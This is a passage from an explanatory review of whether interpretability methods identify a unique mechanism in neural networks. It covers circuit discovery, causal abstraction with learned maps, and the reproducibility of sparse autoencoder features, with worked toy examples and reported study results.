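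The circuit counts in the size and multi-gate experiments are lower bounds, because those searches covered only circuits that omitted more than 30 per cent of the network.

It is hard to extrapolate from this to language models. They are far larger than these networks, which suggests more explanations, but they also learn a huge number of tasks at once, which suggests fewer.

To test more realistic data, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in the MNIST dataset. They could search only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. However, the part they searched was as small as the XOR networks. They accept that their results may not hold for language models, but argue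 that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

### Two pathways that each suffice

In the earlier toy network, nodes A and B each copy the input, and either alone can produce the output. This overdetermined case shows what the usual search does when a network has a spare pathway.

Suppose a researcher tests the nodes by ablation, which means switching off one component and watching the output. Fixing either A or B at 0 changes nothing, because the other node still carries the input. A method that scores each node separately would give both a score of zero and discard them, leaving a circuit that no longer produces the behaviour. ACDC would do better, since it makes each removal permanent before testing the next. If it tests A first, it removes A and returns B, which is now essential, but if it tests B first, it returns A.

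Patching in the other direction gives a different result. If the original input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0, restoring either node alone brings the output back to 1, so each node is sufficient but not necessary.

Ablations are more informative if we use them to test each circuit's predictions. The table shows the outputs when the input is 1. As before, a circuit that omits a node predicts that fixing the node will have no effect.

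| | Ordinary output | A fixed at 0 | B fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes is right every time. In the interventions in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, forcing a node to 1 also singles out that circuit.

Language models also have backup components that contribute little until other components are removed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) recounts two earlier findings. In GPT-2, certain attention heads are largely inactive in normal use but take over when researchers remove the heads that usually do the job. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described a similar "hydra effect", in which another component compensated after they removed an important head or layer.

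We can add a backup to the toy network by letting B copy the input only when A is 0. In ordinary use B never switches on, because A is 1 whenever the input is 1. Yet the circuit with only B passes the faithfulness test, because removing A activates B. Fixing either node at 0 or 1 gives the same outputs as in the original network, so those interventions can't distinguish a backup from a pathway that is always active. We can distinguish them by recording B's activation in an ordinary run.

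### How much does a circuit change from run to run?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits in language models depend on the data and settings used to find them. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2, each with about a billion parameters, on three standard tasks, one of which was to complete a date range with a later year.

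In GPT-2 small, the effect of patching an edge varied across prompts even before any circuits were built. For a typical edge, the standard deviation of the exact effect was about half the mean. It often exceeded the mean when the effect was estimated with a fast gradient approximation.

They then drew 100 random resamples of each dataset, found a circuit for each resample, and measured the overlap between circuits as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72 per cent of their edges. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80.

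The method's settings affected the circuits more than the data did. On the date task, two reasonable configurations produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits shared only three edges but were almost equally accurate, disagreeing with the full model on 20 and 19 per cent of prompts. On another task the circuits also barely overlapped, but they disagreed with the model on roughly 70 to 80 per cent of prompts, so their differences are weak evidence about whether accurate circuits are unique.

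Méloux and colleagues note that we would expect this instability if the task were non-identifiable, but that small samples and poor approximations could also cause it. They tentatively suggest counting a circuit as stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for different circuits. Their main task gives GPT-2 a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives an apple to someone, and the model has to rank "Mary" above "John" as the recipient. After finding one circuit, they searched for another, penalising reuse of the first one's edges.

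The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each gave the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. As Chen and colleagues found more circuits, up to 20, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking.

They argue that backup behaviour can't explain this, because several circuits support the task at once in normal operation. Their evidence is weaker than it appears from the overlap figure. A model with about 96 per cent of its edges set to zero is far from normal operation, and a search through so many possible subsets might assemble a working circuit that the model doesn't normally use.

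They also ran the model with only the first circuit's edges removed. This left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, no better than guessing between two names. Removing one pathway from the toy network does no harm, but the two GPT-2 circuits are not simply spare copies of each other. The 96 shared edges may be crucial, or the edges outside both circuits may interfere when the first circuit is missing.

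### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues tested this on the copying task by varying only how common the words were. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the models' training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three separate samples of prompts per condition for each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits.

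The models initially seemed to handle rare and common words differently. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the largest model, the overlap was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. Circuits for rare words were also larger than those for common words in every model except the smallest.

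To see whether these differences mattered, Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on prompts from the other bands. They also started from the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found in only one band's circuits, and measured accuracy on every band. The edges that seemed special to rare words helped almost as much with common words. In the largest model, adding one band's own edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, so the gain on the other bands was 97 per cent as large. The lowest such figure for any model was 81 per cent. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03.

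The 75 circuits also shared a core. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The smallest model was poor at the task to begin with. The core depends on the three-condition threshold, however, because the edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14 to 71 per cent, and the figure fell as the models grew.

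Makou and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on the circuits. They took activations from a prompt in one band and inserted them into a run on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

The evaluation method can hide all this. Most studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that appears in the circuit, including edges the search rejected. Makou and colleagues compared this looser test with a stricter one that keeps only the selected edges. For the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99 under the looser test and between 0.12 and 0.62 under the stricter one. In the largest model the gap was 0.85, so a researcher using the looser test would have thought this incomplete circuit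 nearly complete.

Finding no difference between the bands is informative only if the tests could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to recall a memorised pairing, depending on the prompt's first token. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. When the researchers ran their usual procedure on these six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

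A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results to the copying task, with edges from one band giving other bands 94 to 99 per cent of the benefit. But both tasks are simple, and a model may gain little from processing common and rare words separately. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge at all text positions at once, so it would not distinguish two bands that used the same edge at different positions.

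### Rival explanations or samples of one mechanism?

When searches find different circuits for the same behaviour, the circuits may be rival explanations, at most one of which is right. Alternatively, the network may have one redundant mechanism, and each search returns a different sample of its parts.

In the toy network, the answer depends on what researchers claim about a circuit. Circuits A and B are each enough to produce the behaviour, and saying so of both involves no conflict. A conflict arises only if researchers call each circuit the mechanism, meaning that the network relies on it alone, which is false of both. A faithfulness score is evidence only that a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour.

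For circuits found on the same task with similar inputs, the evidence favours the view that they are samples. The 75 Pythia circuits differed in their edges, but the differences barely affected which inputs they worked on. Makou and colleagues do not conclude that the models contain several independent pathways. Their results would look the same if many smaller subgraphs of a single pathway were each enough to pass the test. Researchers would have to remove several circuits together to distinguish between these possibilities.

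Not every difference is a sampling difference, though. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the type of content, and tested whether a circuit for one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. A circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item.

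They also showed that one circuit can contain two mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and the circuit for the box task did poorly on addition. A single search on the two datasets mixed together found a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Someone who saw only those last two scores could mistake the circuit for a single mechanism.

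Edge overlap is a poor guide to which of these situations applies. Circuit pairs that transferred in both directions had a median overlap of 0.54, and those that transferred in only one had 0.55. Running each circuit on the other's inputs is more informative.

Whether two prompts use the same circuit can also depend on whether the circuit is defined in terms of whole components or individual neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole components are fairly consistent across examples, but that removing one task's circuit damages an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to their task, but few of the neurons recur across examples.

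Sampling also can't account for everything in the enumeration study. If two searches return different edges, we can combine the edges or keep those that recur. But if one interpretation labels a neuron NAND and another labels it NOR, combining the labels makes no sense. The researcher needs either a test that distinguishes the two interpretations or a better description of the neuron.

### Does choosing the smallest circuit settle it?

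Preferring the smallest circuit that works is a natural rule and a good way to remove edges that do nothing. But when several circuits work, the rule can leave a tie among the smallest and exclude the best one, as in the toy network. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their networks either, and ask whether an entirely different candidate should be rejected for having one extra node.

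Chen and colleagues found a circuit for the name task in GPT-2 with just three edges. None of the three was essential, because the researchers could ban any one of them and still find other good circuits.

It is also hard to know whether a circuit is the smallest that can produce the behaviour. Suppose a behaviour needs either node A, or nodes B and C together. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A, because B and C can still produce the behaviour. It then has to keep both B and C, and returns a circuit twice as large as necessary. In a large network, nobody can check all the alternatives. The circuit's size also depends on the threshold τ. In the Pythia experiments, moving to the next threshold up or down changed the size by a factor of about two or three.

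A smaller circuit may also work on fewer inputs. On the copying task in the largest Pythia model, circuits for the most common band of words contained about 2.5 per cent of the model's edges, and those for the rarest band about 3.2 per cent. Circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1 per cent accurate on common words, but those from the two more common bands were 71.7 per cent accurate on rare words. A researcher who kept only the smallest circuit would therefore have kept one that worked less well on rare words. The pattern did not carry over to subject–verb agreement, so smaller circuits are not always less general.

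Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. On the copying task, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

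## Do interventions settle which algorithm a network runs?

A circuit shows which components produce a behaviour, but not what they compute. Knowing a network's algorithm, meaning which intermediate quantities it computes and how it combines them, would help predict its behaviour on new inputs. Researchers in causal abstraction propose an algorithm, look for its variables in the network's activations, and test the match by intervening on both the variables and the activations. Earlier searches of this kind on tiny XOR networks found that more than one algorithm could pass the test. How strongly a pass supports an algorithm depends on how freely researchers may match activations to variables.

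### Matching an algorithm to a network

The link between the two is a correspondence map, τ, which translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention I,

τ(network's state on x after I) = algorithm's state on τ(x) after τ(I)

Intervening on the network and then translating to the algorithm must give the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

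Researchers can't check every intervention on a large network, so they use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace some activations with the values those activations have when the network runs on another input, the source. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network produces the output that the algorithm predicts.

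Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes AND. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and its two hidden activations are roughly

h₁ = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂

h₂ = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The proposed algorithm stores x₁ in a variable V₁ and x₂ in a variable V₂, then outputs V₁ AND V₂. The simplest correspondence map pairs h₁ with V₁ and h₂ with V₂.

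When the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), swapping the first variable in the algorithm sets V₁ to 1 and leaves V₂ at 1, so the output is "true". In the network, the same swap sets h₁ to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the output is "false" and the match fails.

This is the only failure among the 16 possible pairs of base and source, so the accuracy for V₁ is 15/16, or 94 per cent. A network that always output "false" would score 75 per cent, which makes this result less impressive.

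The algorithm is fine, but the map is wrong because the hidden layer rotates the point (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees, which mixes the two inputs. If we rotate the activations back before each swap and forward again afterwards, every interchange gives the predicted output.

### Learning the map

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues therefore introduced distributed alignment search, which learns it:

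1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and how many dimensions each variable may occupy.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations with the same matrix.
3. Copy one variable's dimensions from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and use gradient descent to adjust the matrix so that the error shrinks.

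The network's weights stay fixed. Dimensions that belong to no variable form a leftover subspace, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as holding activity irrelevant to the behaviour. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to also learn how many dimensions each variable needs, which users previously had to find by trial and error.

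Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that receives four items, w, x, y and z, and reports whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" are both true or both false. The method found a rotation with 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy for an algorithm that computes the two equalities first and then compares them. In both of their tasks, the method did at least as well as the best match between variables and groups of individual neurons that a brute-force search found.

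They also used it to examine what a variable consists of. A language model had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "mammal" in place of "dog". An algorithm with a variable for "the first word implies the second" fitted the model perfectly. But that variable's subspace could be split into one part for each word, so the model was storing the two words there rather than the relation between them. In the equality network, the subspaces for the two equalities could not be split this way.

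These results are good evidence for the method. An interchange tests whether changing a quantity in the activations changes the output, while a probe shows only that the quantity can be read from them. The proposed algorithm must also predict what happens in mixed states that perhaps no single input can produce, so a wrong algorithm has many chances to fail. Geiger and colleagues argue that a faithful match could provide guarantees about a model's behavior.

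### What happens if the map can be anything?

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no restriction on the map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. Their theorem covers interchange interventions and assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can;
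- no layer loses any information about the input;
- at every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

These are mild conditions. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

A small example shows how the map can make a false match succeed. Suppose a network computes AND by copying x₁ and x₂ into two hidden activations and outputting "true" if their sum is above 1.5. A different algorithm for AND first computes V, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are the same, and then outputs "true" if x₂ is 1 and V is 0. The network never compares its inputs, so this algorithm is the wrong account of how the network works.

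The four inputs use only four points in the plane of possible activations. Let the map translate each of them into a pair, consisting of V and a label for the input:

| Input | Pair |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, a) |
| (0, 1) | (1, b) |
| (1, 0) | (1, c) |
| (1, 1) | (0, d) |

If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (0, 0), swapping V gives the pair (0, b), which no ordinary input produces. The algorithm would then output "true", since x₂ is 1 and V is now 0. The map's designer can therefore translate (0, b) back into any unused activations that make the network output "true", such as (5, 5). The algorithm outputs "false" for the other mixed pairs, (1, a), (0, c) and (1, d), so the designer can translate them into (−5, −5), (−6, −6) and (−7, −7). The map is still one-to-one, and the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100 per cent.

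The map is now a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. A linear map can't do this. With a linear map and a fixed base, the sum that the network compares with 1.5 is a linear function of the source's activations plus a constant, so the sums for the sources (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as those for (0, 1) and (1, 0). If the base is (0, 1), the strange algorithm requires the first two sums to exceed 1.5 and the other two not to, which is impossible.

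*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats causal abstraction as a special case of its explanation tasks. The queries are interchange interventions, and each candidate explanation is an algorithm together with a map between the algorithm and the network. If arbitrary maps are allowed, every algorithm for the task fits with zero error, so the interventions can't determine which one the network runs. The remedy for this underspecification is to restrict the candidates.

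### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Proving that a map exists doesn't show that gradient descent will find it, so Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map in practice: single neurons, linear maps, and non-linear maps made from invertible neural networks.

On the equality task, linear maps did much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier ones. A researcher could take this as evidence about where the network holds the two equalities. But non-linear maps were nearly perfectly accurate in every layer, so the apparent location depended on the type of map. The most complex maps also scored above 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

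They then studied Pythia models on the name task from the GPT-2 circuit experiments, in which John gives something to Mary. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, recording whether the giver was mentioned first or second. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights. Such maps also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with two small trained models that had never learned the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly before training and at every stage of it.

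These results go further than the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task. If an untrained model appears to run the algorithm, the ability to solve the task must come from the map. A null test on random networks would therefore have exposed the problem.

Testing the map on new data does not always expose it. The maps generally worked on held-out examples, but accuracy was low when the test prompts used names that had not appeared in the maps' training data. The maps also did not fit every algorithm in practice. For an algorithm that copies the first item in the equality task, all three kinds of map stayed near 50 per cent accuracy. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small.

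Linear maps gave more sensible results on the largest Pythia model, where their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore makes the claim informative again, because the match can fail. But the restriction assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. If the network encodes a variable nonlinearly, a linear search will miss it, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the variable is absent.

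Sutter and colleagues find the linear assumption intuitively plausible for this task but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the relevant features are linear, though the evidence on that is mixed. Otherwise, they recommend examining how accuracy changes as the map becomes more complex. Probing researchers had the same argument about complexity and accuracy and never settled it.

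### Can a linear map find a pathway the network doesn't use?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even a linear intervention can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x into the first and third of three hidden activations, giving (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The signal travels through h₃. The activation h₁ is disconnected because no later part of the network uses it. The activation h₂ is dormant because it is always 0, though a nonzero value would affect the output.

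Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value from x = 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ along this direction only because h₁ differs, but the patch adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. We would see the same output if the direction carried the input, although in an ordinary run the signal never passes through that direction.

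They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task, where the model must track which name came first. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this information in each of two places. One was an MLP layer, which processes each text position separately and which earlier research had found to contribute little to the task. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. For each patch, they measured the percentage it removed of the right name's lead over the wrong name, in logits. A figure above 100 per cent means that the patch puts the wrong name ahead on average.

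| What they patched | Lead removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP layer has 3,072 activations but writes 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from its output. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on these dimensions. Removing the part of the residual-stream direction that the three most relevant attention heads don't read made little difference to its effect.

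When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones, they still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. They therefore expect such directions in any MLP layer between two components that exchange information through the residual stream. They acknowledge that the layer might really contain two signals that cancel out, but think this is unlikely to happen in every such layer.

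In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed the search method, argue mainly that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because good directions can fail it. In the three-activation network, Makelov and colleagues regard the direction of h₃ as the faithful one. But part of it is disconnected too, since some combined changes to h₂ and h₃ cancel in the output. When Wu and colleagues remove that part and patch from x = 5 into x = 1, they get 1.8 instead of 5.

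That figure depends on whether we restore the direction to length 1 after removing the disconnected part, which shortens it. Wu and colleagues leave it short. If we restore it, as Makelov and colleagues do in their experiments, the output is 5. But the suspicious direction then also gives 5, so the test doesn't separate the two directions in this network with either calculation. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer makes the suspicious direction look like the faithful one. They rely on the boundaries between real components, such as MLP layers and attention heads, to make the distinction meaningful in GPT-2.

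Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They regard flipping 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything, since they routinely report much higher figures in their own studies. Makelov and colleagues measured the lead because several components often share a job, so a component that removes half the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction matches only a trivial algorithm that returns the source's answer, and that it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

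They largely agree about GPT-2 itself. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got about 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP layer. They also accept that directions like the one in the MLP layer will be common, but call these directions facts about the network's geometry rather than illusions.

Makelov and colleagues showed that a successful patch doesn't prove that the network normally uses the patched subspace. Their best evidence is the result with random weights, because nothing the layer learned can explain it. Wu and colleagues showed that having a disconnected part is not enough reason to reject a direction. The remaining disagreement is about what a researcher is claiming. If the claim is only that changing a direction would change the output, the MLP direction qualifies, at least weakly. If the claim is that the model uses the direction in ordinary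 runs, the researcher also needs to show which components write to it and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues did this for the residual stream, and recommend searching there because later layers at that text position can get information from earlier ones only through it.

### Which conditions make recovery possible?

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study what has to be fixed in advance for an intervention to have a definite meaning. They consider networks whose activations divide into blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm. Some methods for learning representations can recover the blocks but not the coordinates inside them. Zaghw and colleagues prove that recovering the blocks is enough, because any one-to-one change within a block preserves every match built on those blocks. Moving coordinates to new positions also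 preserves every match, provided that the record of which coordinates belong to which variable is updated accordingly. Any other change breaks at least one match.

Their example of a harmful change replaces two binary values (x₁, x₂) with (y₁, y₂), where y₁ is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 in the old description means copying y₂ into y₁ in the new one, so a simple intervention on one variable becomes an operation that depends on the other. The unrestricted map in the AND example mixed the two inputs in much the same way.

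They also trained autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, on artificial data with known factors. They could take an edit to one block of a reference network and apply it to four independently trained networks with little error, but six others reconstructed the data too poorly to use. The theorem takes the blocks, the algorithm and the correct match as given, so it doesn't show how to find them in a language model.

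Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Then they check whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. They score the pair near 1 if the variant is closer only about half the time, as it should be when the networks share an algorithm, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

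The test was calibrated on hand-built transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of their algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

On the name task, similarity scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This pattern agrees with earlier circuit studies, so researchers might be able to interpret a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to a larger one. The agreement is not fully independent evidence, because Sun and Toneva used the circuits from those studies to make the variants. They also measure similarity by how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into the other's, so their method still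 relies on a form of the linear assumption.

Papers rarely state assumptions like these. *Position* audited ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section listing the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed some of them, and four stated none. Five used a score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without explaining why the score would identify the mechanism, and three more did so in part.

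The coders also found no dedicated section in a larger sample of 30 papers, but they had only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found one. They judged that 19 to 26 of the 30 used a score in place of an argument, depending on how the audit resolved disagreements between coders. Neither sample was random, so the figures don't estimate how common the problem is across the field.

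*Position* recommends that authors state whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. Authors who use distributed alignment search could state that the map is linear and report its accuracy on an untrained copy of the network and on inputs unlike those used to learn the map.

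## When does sparsity recover the features a network uses?

Researchers can test whether a network runs an algorithm only after proposing the algorithm and its variables. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find the variables without such a proposal. An SAE is a small, separately trained network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature the network uses. This requires that the activations have only one good sparse decomposition and that training finds it.

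### More features than dimensions

Individual neurons are the obvious place to look for features, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than its layers have dimensions. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give the example of a model that reads about a muddy footprint and a broken window and has to predict the word "burglary". Its activation at that point would be roughly

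x = h₁·v₁ + h₂·v₂ + …

where v₁ is the direction for "muddy footprint", v₂ is the direction for "broken window", and h₁ and h₂ say how strongly each is present. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore store thousands of features with little interference, as long as only a few are active at once.

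Recovering the features means working back from x to the directions and their strengths. A basic SAE computes

z = ReLU(W·x + b)

x̂ = D·z + c

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, or atoms. The list z, which gives the strength of each atom, is the code. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise the average of

||x − x̂||² + λ·Σ|zⱼ|

The first term measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the activation, and the second is a penalty that favours codes with few non-zero entries. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of each code.

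With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, finding a code means solving 768 equations in 4,096 unknowns. These equations have infinitely many solutions, as the single equation x₁ + x₂ = 2 did, so we need the regulariser to narrow them down by favouring sparse codes.

### Two codes for one point

Sparsity does not always leave just one code, even when the dictionary is known. Take three atoms in a plane: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1)/√2. The point (2, 1) has two codes that use two atoms each:

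(2, 1) = 2·a + 1·b

(2, 1) = 1·a + √2·c

Both codes reproduce the point exactly. If strengths can be negative, so does a third, −1·b + 2√2·c. An SAE that penalises the absolute values of the strengths would favour the second code, whose strengths add up to about 2.41, over the first, whose strengths add up to 3, even if the network had built the point from a and b.

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with all strengths nonzero, adds up to zero. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different codes with at most k atoms each. If an activation had two such codes, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k atoms that adds up to zero, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2k.

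In the example, any two atoms are linearly independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. This makes one-atom codes unique, but two-atom codes would need a spark above 4. Subtracting the two codes for (2, 1) gives a + b − √2·c, which equals zero.

Any d + 1 atoms in d dimensions are dependent, so the guarantee needs at least 2k dimensions. A plane has too few dimensions for two-atom codes, but 768 dimensions are well above the 80 needed for 40 active atoms. It is hard to tell whether a particular large dictionary meets the condition. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that computing the spark is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for large dictionaries in general.

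The spark also ignores stability. Two atoms that point in almost the same direction are independent, but a tiny error in the activation could shift the credit from one to the other. The restricted isometry property deals with this. It requires some δ below 1 such that, for every code z with at most 2k active atoms,

(1 − δ)·||z||² ≤ ||D·z||² ≤ (1 + δ)·||z||²

So the dictionary must not shrink or stretch a sparse code too much. If two k-atom codes give activations that differ by ε, the codes themselves differ by at most ε/√(1 − δ). Identical activations therefore imply identical codes, and a small change in the activation allows only a small change in the code. The three atoms fail this condition for k = 2, because the code (1, 1, −√2) has a squared length of 4 but produces an activation of zero. For k = 1 they satisfy it with δ of about 0.71.

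### Learning the dictionary as well

An SAE must learn its atoms from the same activations it decomposes, which is harder than decomposing them with known atoms. The data must be varied enough, because two features that always occur together in the same proportions look like one combined feature.

Several theorems show that recovery is possible under ideal conditions. Wang and colleagues change the training objective so that atoms have a fixed order. They prove that the best solution is the true dictionary, with its atoms in order of frequency, if the dictionary's spark is above 2k, the strengths are non-negative and some features are more common than others. In a test with 100 known atoms in 80 dimensions, the average similarity between the learned and true atoms was 0.81, against 0.48 for an ordinary SAE (1 means identical directions). On Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, the method's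 most significant atoms agreed better between training runs than those of related methods, but its average agreement over all atoms was lower.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues prove that their training algorithm, which adjusts how easily each atom switches on, recovers every feature if the data follow their statistical model. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) shows that a trained classifier's activations can also inherit the spark condition from the process that generated its data.

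Researchers can't check whether these conditions hold in a language model, because nobody knows its true features. They can check whether training an SAE twice on the same activations produces the same features, as it should if the features are identifiable and training works.

### Same data, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this check. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. They then paired up the features of the two SAEs so as to make the pairs as similar as possible. They did this once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's, and counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0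 for perpendicular ones.)

SAEs with 131,000 atoms, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30 per cent of their features. SAEs with 32,000 atoms, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent. Even with nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight SAEs.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict well where the feature would be active. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

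They attribute the differences to the many local minima of the training objective, where small changes to the weights bring no improvement. A problem with many local minima can still be identifiable, because the best of them might be unique, but the researcher cannot tell whether a run has reached it.

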